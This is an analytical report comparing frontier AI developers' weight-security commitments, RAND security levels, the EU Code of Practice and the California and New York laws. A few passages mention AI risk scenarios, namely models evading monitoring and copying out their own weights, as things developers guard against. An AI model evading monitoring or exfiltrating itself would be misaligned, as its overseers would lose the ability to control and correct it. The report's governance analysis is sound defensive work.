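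Meta's promise to prevent theft is weaker at critical risk than at high risk, although the theft of a critical model would do more harm. The promise is unqualified at high risk, but at critical risk it applies only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may be admitting that nobody can guarantee to stop every thief, but "commercially practicable" is about cost, and Meta does not say how expensive a control would have to be before the company could leave it out.

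Another passage suggests that Meta would secure critical models much more strictly. Meta writes that it would have to limit access to the weights to a team too small to continue active development. It would resume work only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This amounts to a pause, even though Meta changed the prescribed response at this level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" in the 2026 version.

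Meta names almost no individual security controls. It maintains a baseline of controls for the weights of the frontier models it releases but does not list those controls, so it is unclear what "heightened" access controls would add. Meta promises to include an overview of its weight security in the preparedness report that accompanies each major release, so more detail may emerge, though it can redact these reports to protect trade secrets.

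The capability thresholds are far more exact than the security requirements they trigger. For cyberattacks, Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and moves on to harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model takes over a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off any alerts, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

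Meta's threat scenarios for chemical and biological weapons range from small groups with little skill using known weapons to well-resourced experts developing new ones. In 2026, Meta added loss of control as a risk area, with scenarios that include a model evading monitoring and AI development moving too fast for the company to test new abilities. Meta lists a model's ability to copy its own weights out of the company as a subject for further research, so it does not yet trigger any security tier.

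Meta's line between high and critical risk is hard to draw for chemical and biological weapons. Part of its test for a critical model is whether the model could contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, including after someone steals the weights. Almost any model that would be dangerous once deployed would also be dangerous once stolen, so a strict reading would make most high-risk models critical. Meta can avoid that result only by judging theft to be unlikely, in which case a model's security tier would depend on how good Meta's security already is. OpenAI's 2023 threshold for autonomous models was circular in the same way.

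Version 2 lowers the threshold for the high level. In 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the model was essential to it. Now the model need only be a material factor. More models should therefore receive the heightened controls, but Meta commits only to having them in place before it considers a model for deployment. It typically repeats its tests near the end of training, so a dangerous model could spend some time with only the baseline protection.

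### Microsoft

Microsoft first issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 and revised it in February 2026. OpenAI published a separate document with the same title three months after that revision. Microsoft's framework covers its own leading models and any other company's model that it fine-tunes using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It does not set a tier for other companies' models that Microsoft only hosts.

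Microsoft requires that a high-risk model have security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which closely resembles RAND's description of its third class of attack. Microsoft cites *Securing AI Model Weights* as a source of good practice and says it uses the RAND levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but it does not say which level it aims for. It also does not define "insider", so it is unclear whether the term includes a trained spy on its staff. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3.

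Microsoft gives three examples of what it requires for high-risk models:

- restricted access to the weights of its most capable models, with exceptions for core research and for safety and security teams
- several layers of security in case one fails, and encrypted weights
- advanced red-team exercises that simulate attackers trying to steal the weights, with outside testers where appropriate

The third requirement is the most useful because it directly tests whether someone could take the weights. Microsoft does not say what result would count as a failure, or whether it would publish one. Its access rule is less reassuring because it leaves the weights open to the researchers best placed to copy them. Microsoft does not include a second person's approval among its examples.

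Microsoft's models that pose a critical risk are supposed to have "the highest level of security safeguards", but the company has not settled what these are. It says that security practices need further work and investment before they can protect such models effectively. The first of two measures that it says the requirements will "likely" include is hardened workstations that resist tampering and keep detailed logs. Google described almost the same measure in its 2024 scale and matched it to roughly SL4.

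The second is a physical limit on how much data can pass between the systems that hold the weights and the outside world, which makes theft slow because the weights are so large. At one megabit per second, one terabyte would take about three months to transfer (8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds). Answers to users are much smaller than the weights, so a model could still do useful work behind such a limit. But a busy public service would need a faster connection, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

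Microsoft doesn't say which attackers its critical tier is meant to stop. The workstations and the bandwidth limit would help against capable intruders, but without a stated attacker nobody can tell when the tier's protections are complete.

The thresholds for these tiers cover three areas:

| Area | High risk | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** | Meaningfully helps an expert to make a new weapon, or someone with a general science education to make a known one | Meaningfully helps an expert to make a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
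| **Cyberattacks** | Meaningfully helps people with low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks | Helps a low-skilled person to find and exploit major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets |
| **Autonomy** | Completes a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

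Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in February 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for either, so a model with those abilities alone would not trigger stronger security.

Microsoft tests for early signs of these abilities during a model's initial training, after each main stage of training, and before deployment. It repeats the tests at least every six months. Any model in the testing programme gets baseline protection, which Microsoft calls robust but does not describe. Because testing starts early, Microsoft has a better chance than Meta of raising security before it finishes training a dangerous model.

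Microsoft's risk rating may be too low for preventing theft. The company says the rating reflects a model before mitigation, but in setting it, Microsoft may also consider the effect of "potential system-level mitigations", such as filters on its own service. A stolen copy would lack these filters. If Microsoft lowered a model's rating because of them, it would also lower the model's security against theft.

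After applying its safeguards, Microsoft retests the model to check that its risk is now low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough, which is a firmer commitment to stop than Google's or Amazon's. However, the retest measures what the model will do for a user, and protecting the weights better does not change that result. A model could therefore pass while its weights remained easy to steal.

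### Amazon

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. The framework sets one capability threshold in each of three areas and describes a single set of protections, mostly those of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business.

Amazon does not say how skilled or well-resourced a thief its defences should withstand. It writes that it has long protected sensitive data from external and internal threats, and that its teams are learning to track "advanced threat actors" who try to get around the security of AI models.

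The controls are much more specific than Meta's. Amazon says that it:

- trains and runs its models in isolated networks, on servers designed to protect data even while they are processing it
- encrypts model data and the intermediate copies it saves during training, using keys from a certified key management service
- allows access only to members of approved groups, who must log in from a company-managed device with a hardware token
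- checks the backgrounds of new employees where local law allows, and watches for unusual access to sensitive material
- keeps the people who build and run its data centres out of the software that runs there
- logs and films access to data centres, and keeps the records for at least ten years

An auditor could check most of these. Amazon also uses two-person rules for "more sensitive operations", which could stop an employee from stealing weights alone, but it does not say whether copying weights is such an operation. It lets staff keep temporary local copies of model data for experiments only if they are encrypted. Encryption protects the data if someone loses a laptop, but does little against a researcher authorised to decrypt it. Anthropic strictly limits where copies may be stored, even under ASL-2.

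Amazon's thresholds are fairly high:

- **Weapons:** the model gives expert instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them.
- **AI research:** the model replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of models that pose severe risks.

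Amazon promises security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights or guardrails of any model that reaches one of these thresholds. Protecting the guardrails matters because an intruder who can switch off a filter may not need to copy the weights. But Amazon's examples of these measures are practices it already uses, so a model that reaches a threshold might get no extra protection.

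Amazon calls its present controls the baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is designing and expects to have ready at about the time its models reach the thresholds. It has not said what these approaches are or which attackers they are meant to stop. Amazon may therefore end up with several levels of security in practice, but its framework describes only one.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a threshold until it has appropriate safeguards, but it doesn't promise to stop training the model. Its only example of adequate safeguards is that malicious people can no longer reliably get the model to use the dangerous ability, which again measures misuse and not theft. Whenever a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must report this to its chief security officer, so the person responsible for protecting the weights should know at once.

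### xAI

In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) said its security was already "sufficient" to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This claim is unusually bold, because most developers describe what they intend to do, or say only that their security is designed to stop certain attackers.

The claim was also broad. Taken literally, it covered organised criminals, industrial spies and xAI's own employees, unless they were acting for a government. It also covered the roughly ten non-state groups with state-like resources that Anthropic excludes from ASL-3. To support the claim, xAI listed three controls: encrypted weights, access based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers.

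*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, called the claim "not credible" and objected that xAI neither justified it nor mentioned any future security plans. The complaint about evidence is fair, because the three controls are common among technology companies, and a company could have all of them and still lose its weights to a skilled criminal group. Readers had no reason to believe the claim, though this doesn't show that xAI's security was weak.

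xAI (2026) dropped the claim in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 and promised to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its protections are designed to stop. These include sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders and "state-sponsored actors". The company will review the goal at least once a year but does not promise to publish it.

xAI's 2026 list of attackers is longer and includes states, but the promise is harder to test. Theft by a criminal group would have disproved the 2025 claim. The 2026 wording, like Google's for Level 2+, describes only what the protections are designed to do, so a theft alone would not disprove it. xAI also does not specify which kind of state operation it means.

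xAI still gives the same three examples of controls. It has added that its security standards are based on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, and that outside SOC 2 assessments support them. These additions make xAI's security easier to check, but they do not explain how a company that claimed in December to stop non-state thieves would now stop state-sponsored ones.

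The need for protection had also grown in those six months. In December, xAI cited outside tests showing that its models were less capable at hacking than human professionals. By June, it wrote that leading models in general could already meaningfully help attackers, including well-resourced groups, plan attacks, develop exploits and carry out whole hacking campaigns.

xAI has no capability threshold for weight security. The December framework did set two numerical limits on releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Neither limit affected how well xAI protected the weights. The June framework omits both figures and refers to "risk tiers" without defining them or connecting them to security.

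Because xAI applies the same security to every model, it cannot leave a dangerous model underprotected by misjudging its risk. But this works only if that security is strong enough for the most dangerous model, and xAI does not say how strong it is.

Both versions also include measures against distillation, which Anthropic no longer covers in its ASL-2 standard. xAI wants to stop others from collecting large numbers of reasoning traces to train their own models. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers.

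### G42 and other developers

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, launched its framework in February 2025. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), the company first looks for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation, with help from outside experts. A governance board led by its chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, oversees the process.

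G42 has four Security Mitigation Levels to protect against theft of weights, breaches of sensitive data and unauthorised access. It has a separate four-step scale for safeguards while people use a model. The company summarises the security levels as follows:

| Level | G42's label | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic Open | No significant security risk, so G42 might release the model openly |
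| 2 | Protected Controlled | Access controls, red-team exercises and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Encrypted Zero-Trust | Encryption, access that needs more than one party, and checks on every request, even from inside the network |
| 4 | Maximum Fortress | "Maximum security measures" |

Each level up to Level 3 adds something concrete to the one before. Level 3 is the most informative because it requires more than one party for access, which directly addresses the risk of an employee copying the weights alone. Microsoft's examples do not address that risk. The summary does not name any control that Level 4 adds to Level 3.

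G42's level numbers only have meaning within its own scale. Encryption first appears at Level 3, for example, whereas Amazon encrypts the model data it stores on its cloud regardless of the model's capabilities. The summary also describes the levels by their controls rather than the attackers they should stop, so readers cannot tell from it whether G42's Level 3 is stronger than Microsoft's tier for high-risk models.

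Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Besides the developers already discussed, they include the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian company Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Magic, an American developer of coding models. In its AGI Readiness Policy, Magic promised not to deploy its most advanced coding models until it had tested them for dangerous abilities and put safeguards in place, according to the August 2024 edition, but that promise does not protect the models from theft before deployment.

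The August 2024 edition found that the three earliest frameworks all committed their developers to protecting more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. The later frameworks do not fit this description well. xAI has no security tiers, and Amazon has not said which more sophisticated thieves its planned measures would stop. Meta requires more security as risk rises, but does not say that the added security should stop more capable attackers.

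None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of leading models for anyone to download, so a security tier could protect those weights only until their release.

### Open release as an alternative to protection

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to guard them, so G42's lowest security level is for models it might release openly. Similarly, Meta can release a model at moderate risk or lower without specific safeguards against catastrophe, and the security the model needs depends on how Meta plans to release it.

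Meta argues that open release lets outsiders assess a model's abilities for themselves, which can improve AI testing in general. This is a good reason not to spend heavily on preventing theft of a model that could not contribute to a catastrophe. The weights still need protection until the tests are complete, because nobody knows until then whether the model is safe to publish.

Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta would not release a high-risk model. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is difficult for open models because, as Meta recognises, retraining can remove the safeguards. Before publishing weights, Meta trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable others could make it. It also tests its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. Few safeguards are likely to survive retraining, so in practice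 Meta would have to keep most high-risk models closed.

Someone who steals a model can retrain it, just as someone who downloads an open model can. Yet Meta assumes a weaker attacker when it tests closed models. Its cyberattack tests routinely include retraining only if it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. A model that would rate as high risk in an open release could therefore rate as moderate if Meta plans to keep it closed. It would then not get the heightened security that applies to high-risk models, even though a thief could make it high-risk by retraining it.

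Meta also considers its own security when it judges whether the safeguards on a closed model are sufficient. This is reasonable, because a model that only Meta can run is less dangerous than one that anyone can run. But part of the safety case for a closed model then depends on nobody stealing the weights, and Meta does not say how capable an attacker its security can withstand.

One company's open release can also affect how well others protect their models. Microsoft judges a model's danger partly by how much it adds to existing tools, including open models. Google makes a similar allowance when comparable public models have weaker protection. Both rules make sense if an open model is as capable as the protected one, since a thief would then gain little by stealing it. But the comparison needs care, because a model that is only slightly better overall could be much better at the one task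 that matters to an attacker.

Open release is also permanent, so a developer cannot withdraw a published model if researchers later find a way to draw new abilities out of it. Meta tests its models with current tools and may also consider how those models would work in combination with others, but it cannot test them with tools that do not yet exist. The developer of a closed model can respond to such a discovery by tightening its security, unless someone has already taken the weights.

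### The developers compared

| Developer | Version | Is security graded? | Strongest attacker named for theft | Does it cite RAND's levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | Yes, by three risk levels, with few controls named | Unspecified internal and external attackers | No |
| **Microsoft** | February 2026 | Yes, with a baseline and tiers for high and critical risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at high risk; none at critical | Yes, as a benchmark, without choosing a level |
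| **Amazon** | February 2025 | No; one set of protections, with stronger measures planned | Unspecified external and internal threats | Not in the main text |
| **xAI** | 30 June 2026 | No | State-sponsored attackers, as part of its Security Goal | No |
| **G42** | Company summary of its February 2025 framework | Yes, in four levels | None in the summary | Not in the summary |

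## What do laws and general security standards add?

Several developers cite general security standards to support their security claims. Anthropic refers to SOC 2 in its ASL-2 standard, xAI to NIST 800-171, and OpenAI to ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Since 2025, new rules in the European Union, California and New York have also covered the security of advanced AI models. The standards can show that a company runs its security programme properly, and the laws make some of its written promises enforceable. Neither the standards nor the laws require a developer to reach a particular RAND level.

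### What the general standards check

| Standard | What it covers | What a company can obtain | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 27001** | An international standard for managing information security: assessing risks, choosing controls and reviewing the results | A certificate from an outside auditor, covering the part of the business the company put forward | Pass or fail |
| **SOC 2** | Controls for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as confidentiality and privacy | A report from an independent accountant. Type I covers the design of the controls on one date, and Type II also covers whether they worked over a period of months | No levels |
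| **NIST SP 800-53** | A US government catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, counting refinements | No certificate; organisations select controls from it | Low, moderate and high baselines, according to the harm a breach would cause |
| **FedRAMP** | A US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, based on NIST's catalogue | Authorisation to serve those agencies, normally after an independent assessment | Mainly low, moderate and high, as in NIST's baselines |

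Laws and general security standards do not place a company on the RAND scale. Under ISO 27001, a company decides how much risk it will accept, and the auditor checks that it manages that risk systematically. A SOC 2 auditor might take a sample of former employees and check that each lost access on time. This check is useful, but it does not show whether ten professionals with several months and $1 million could reach the model weights. SL3 should stop roughly that level of outside attack.

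FedRAMP comes closer because its assessors also try to break in. But its levels depend on how much harm a breach would do, whereas RAND's depend on how strong an attack the system can withstand. A service at the high baseline should be harder to attack than one at the low baseline, but no rule converts either baseline into an SL number. NIST's catalogue includes approval by two people, one of RAND's example measures for SL3, but NIST leaves it out of all three baselines. A company could therefore meet the high baseline and still let an administrator copy a sensitive file alone.

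Certificates are better evidence for individual controls, if they cover the right systems. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001 and three related standards on cloud services and privacy. It says the programme protects model weights as well as customer data. It does not say whether its ISO certificate and SOC 2 audits cover the systems on which it trains and stores its leading models.

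### The security goal in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

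Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory must write a Security Goal that names the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and "insider threats". The glossary describes the outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company.

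These figures are almost the same as RAND's for OC3, but in euros instead of dollars. The Commission's definition of insiders is broader than most developers' definitions. It includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that copy out their own weights, and it also covers accidental leaks.

A signatory's security goal must also include any "other expected threat actors", based on its models' current and expected capabilities. If a foreign government would badly want a model, the goal might therefore have to include states. But the Commission doesn't mention states here, and the signatory is the first to judge which actors to expect.

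The Commission published the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 11 March 2025, as reported in CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That draft called for measures that at least met RAND's SL3 target, according to *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary on the Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch. In the final text, RAND's report is only an example of guidance with which a signatory may compare its security.

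The final Code therefore still covers attackers roughly like those in SL3, but it does not require SL3 itself. RAND's goal is that a system can "likely" thwart such attackers, while the Code calls for measures "intended to protect against" them. Signatories must also obtain assurance that their measures meet the goal, which narrows the difference, but the Code does not specify how likely success has to be.

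The duty to secure a model lasts until the developer publishes its weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply if the model is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption resembles the allowances that Google and Microsoft make for comparable public models, but it is narrower than Google's, which also takes into account competitors' poor protection of closed models.

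### The Code's list of mitigations

The European Commission adds 25 objectives to the goal, each paired with at least one measure. For example, one objective is that the developer must be able to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the paired measure is a secure register of every device and location that holds one. A developer can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

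This is a sensible compromise between a goal and a checklist. Unlike Google's commitment to RAND's goals alone, it ensures that at least the regulator learns what a company does in place of each missing measure. Some measures apply only "as appropriate", and developers can phase in the required security as a model becomes more capable.

The list nevertheless omits one of the most useful controls against insiders, the requirement in RAND's SL3 benchmark that a second person approve access to the weights. It does include background checks, limits on who has access, and alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage.

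OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly as a public summary for the Code, and Google published Level 2+ nine months after the Code's final text came out. The two resemble different parts of the Code's list.

| Part of the Code's list | Examples from the Code | OpenAI's published measures | Google's examples for Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General security** | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, software updates | No separate row | None |
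| **Unreleased weights** | Register of all copies; alerts about copying; strong encryption; hardware that protects weights during use, where appropriate | Encryption, monitoring, logs, approval by several people, site inspections | None |
| **Access through software interfaces** | Authorised people and software only, checked at least every six months; limits on output | Authorised staff only, regular reviews, rate limits | None |
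| **Insiders** | Background checks, training, sandboxes around models, checks for tampering with training data | Screening, training, monitoring, sandboxes | Insider risk teams, background checks, reviews of training data, sandboxes for untrusted inputs |
| **Assurance** | Outside reviews, red-team exercises, rewards for reporting flaws, tests of staff integrity, a team that responds to intrusions | Red-team exercises, penetration tests, SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification, round-the-clock response | Red-team exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers, searches for intruders, round-the-clock response |

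OpenAI's four row headings match the last four parts of the Code's list almost word for word, and one, "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", is identical. The measures below the headings match less well. OpenAI does not mention a register of copies, protection of the weights while a model is running, or checks for tampering with training data. One of its example access controls, approval by several people, goes beyond the Code. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, so it may have the missing measures, but the public cannot confirm that from the summary.

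The general standards fall short in the assurance row. The Code requires assurance that the measures meet the Security Goal, but neither an ISO certificate nor a SOC 2 report requires testing a company against the attackers named in that goal. A red-team exercise could provide such a test if the testers had resources comparable to those attackers', but OpenAI does not say what resources its testers get.

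Google follows the Code most closely on insiders and assurance. Its description of reviewing training data "for signs of tampering" nearly matches the Code's wording. Both texts include sandboxes, but the Code's are meant to stop a model from copying itself out, while Google's are for processing untrusted inputs. Google lists no special measures for the weights themselves among its Level 2+ examples, although it refers to access management and hardened interfaces elsewhere.

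The Code may also explain the "+" in Level 2+, for which Google gave little reason. Google added insiders and well-resourced outsiders, which RAND's SL2 alone would not have covered. These are close to the two groups that the Code requires every Security Goal to include. Google has not confirmed this link, and the outsiders it describes could be weaker than the Code's.

### Whether the public can see the Security Goal

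A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that states its Security Goal, describes all its security measures and explains how they meet the goal. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories must publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets.

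This explains some of the gaps in the public documents, but naming a broad class of attacker would give a thief little help. OpenAI's summary includes a row on insiders but names no class of outside attacker, so it does not state a complete Security Goal. The Code also requires a developer's full framework to describe, at a high level, which security measures each risk tier needs. OpenAI's summary has three risk tiers but only one set of security measures.

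Among the other signatories, Google, Microsoft and xAI name both required groups in their published policies, though Google and Microsoft do so only for models that reach certain thresholds. xAI also uses the Code's term "Security Goal". Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, but the Code's definition appears to include many of them. Amazon's framework, which is older than the final Code, does not specify which attackers it covers.

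A company with a narrow public tier may still be complying with the Code, because it could have given the AI Office a broader goal.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices meant to stop insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

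The law thus requires developers to describe how they secure model weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Each developer chooses which attackers to resist, which controls to use and whether to grade them. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but lawmakers did not name any, so a developer could cite ISO 27001, RAND's report or both. It can redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

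SB 53 has more force once a developer has published its framework. A developer that doesn't comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a large developer, though a public lawsuit might do more damage.

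Lawmakers weakened the enforcement provisions before passing the bill. The maximum penalty had been $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's history, includes an earlier version that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its published protocol. Without those audits, the attorney general has to find breaches by other means, and a breach of internal security is hard to see from outside. Employees who assess or manage the relevant risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, according to the committee analysis.

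This arrangement gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. If a company promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, a single unapproved copy violates its framework. But if it promises "appropriate" controls, the attorney general would have to show that the controls were inappropriate. A developer can also lawfully weaken its framework by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days, and the law does not require anyone to approve the justification.

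The law's effect also depends on which document a company designates as its framework. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, not the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke a High security practice that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the penalty for breaching its own framework might not apply. A false public statement about that practice could still be unlawful if it misled people about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

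SB 53 does little to reveal thefts. Developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to AGORA's copy of the law. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer might therefore not have to report the theft of a model if the thief kept the copy secret. The EU Code is much stricter. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories should normally report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

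### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the original text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act therefore probably requires developers to describe their weight security much as SB 53 does, and again lets them choose which attackers to consider and which controls to use.

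Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts New York's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue over false statements or a failure to meet reporting obligations. The firm does not list a developer's breach of its own framework as a separate ground for suing, so New York's power to punish that is less clear than California's. The amended law may include that power along with the other Californian provisions. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers, which could make breaches easier to find if the office examines security as well as paperwork.

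## Which RAND level does each developer's tier match?

Google is the only developer that assigns RAND levels to its own tiers, and its Level 2+ falls between two RAND levels. Anthropic names SL4 in its 2026 policy, but only in its recommendations to the industry. For every other tier, readers have to infer the RAND level from the policy's wording.

### Matching by attackers and by controls

One way to match a tier to a RAND security level (SL) is to find the operational capacity (OC) class of each attacker the tier names and see which level covers them. For example, a tier that names organised criminals and insiders points to SL3, because RAND puts both in OC3.

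To match a RAND level, a developer's tier must cover the whole class of attackers at that level, and the developer must claim that its measures will, in RAND's word, "likely" stop them. A developer that says only that it designed its measures with certain attackers in mind has claimed less than that.

The other way to match a tier to a RAND level is to compare the tier's controls with RAND's benchmark for each level. A tier that required every control in the SL3 benchmark would look like SL3 even if it didn't name the attackers it was meant to stop.

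The two methods can give different results. Adding an attacker to a list costs a company almost nothing, but controls cost money and slow researchers down, so a policy can list stronger attackers than the company's controls would stop. A policy can also list only weaker attackers than the controls would stop, if the company has a strong control but is unwilling to promise that it will work.

Most policies give only examples of their controls, so a company may have measures its policy doesn't mention. Comparing tiers by their controls therefore tends to underrate companies that publish little. Companies that promise a lot tend to be overrated when tiers are compared by the attackers they are meant to stop.

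There is also no agreed checklist for comparing controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published two years after RAND's report, suggests that new standards could specify what each security level "concretely requires" in technical controls, access policies and monitoring.

Where the methods disagree, the attackers a tier is meant to stop should determine its RAND level, because RAND defines its levels by that goal. The tier's controls then help readers judge how far to trust the match.

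### Google's Level 2+

Google built Level 2+ on RAND's SL2 and added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. RAND places insiders and organised criminals in OC3, the class of attackers SL3 is meant to stop, so Level 2+ approaches SL3 in the attackers it addresses.

How close Google's tier comes to SL3 depends partly on what Google means by "well-resourced", and Google gives no figures. It might mean a gang with $100,000, which falls between the OC2 budget limit of $10,000 and the OC3 limit of $1 million, or it might mean the ten professionals with $1 million whom SL3 should stop.

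Google's description of its next tier, Level 3, is better evidence. Google aligns Level 3 with RAND's goal for SL3 and says in a footnote that the tier may consist of measures aligned with Level 2+ and some additional ones. Google would not need the additional measures if Level 2+ already met that goal, so it seems to regard Level 2+ as weaker than SL3, although it names much the same attackers for Level 2+ as RAND does for SL3.

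Comparing controls suggests a lower RAND level than comparing attackers does. Google's dedicated insider risk teams resemble the insider threat programme in RAND's SL3 list, but Google does not mention a second person's approval until Level 3. It describes its general approach to AI security as "defense-in-depth", with protection at every layer from data to applications. This is broadly similar to RAND's two independent layers, but it does not commit Google to two separate barriers that a thief would have to defeat.

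One of Google's examples is red-team exercises, which may simulate advanced persistent threat groups. Many of these groups work for governments, so Google's testers could imitate stronger attackers than the tier covers. If Google published the results, outsiders would learn more from them than from the tier's number, but running these tests does not commit Google to stopping such attackers.

Level 2+ therefore builds on SL2 in its baseline and controls, but the attackers it covers are close to those of SL3. The text supports placing it between SL2 and SL3, but nothing more precise. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of GovAI's team, also describes the tier as building on SL2. It welcomes the higher standard, especially for insiders, but does not equate it with SL3.

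### Anthropic's ASL-3

ASL-3 matches SL3 well on outside attackers, because it covers organised criminals and corporate spies. It also covers state campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods, but this does not bring the tier closer to SL4. RAND grades operations regardless of who runs them, and an untargeted state campaign is closer to OC2 than to OC4.

The match does not extend to insiders. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An angry engineer who works on those systems every day therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, even with no training in espionage and no foreign backer.

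RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a disgruntled employee with significant access. ASL-3 thus excludes the insiders who are most important to stop under SL3, and covers those who would have the most difficulty reaching the weights. *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement about a week before announcing that ASL-3 protections were in force. Although Anthropic had called the change minor, it was substantial by RAND's levels, because a tier that excludes these insiders cannot reach SL3, however well it stops outsiders.

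Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The formal standard is narrower than this description, which a reader could easily take to mean SL3.

Anthropic's controls look stronger than its attacker scope because they include two-person approval, the SL3 measure that most directly stops an employee from acting alone. Google names insiders without excluding any but doesn't list two-person approval, so its attacker scope looks stronger than its controls.

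| What SL3 involves | Google's Level 2+ | Anthropic's ASL-3 from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop organised criminals | Names well-resourced non-state outsiders, without figures | In scope |
| Stop insiders | Names insiders, without exclusions | Only insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights |
| More than one person approves sensitive access | Not among the examples until Level 3 | Among the reported measures |
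| Programme to detect insider threats | Insider risk teams, as an example | In a non-binding plan from 2024 |
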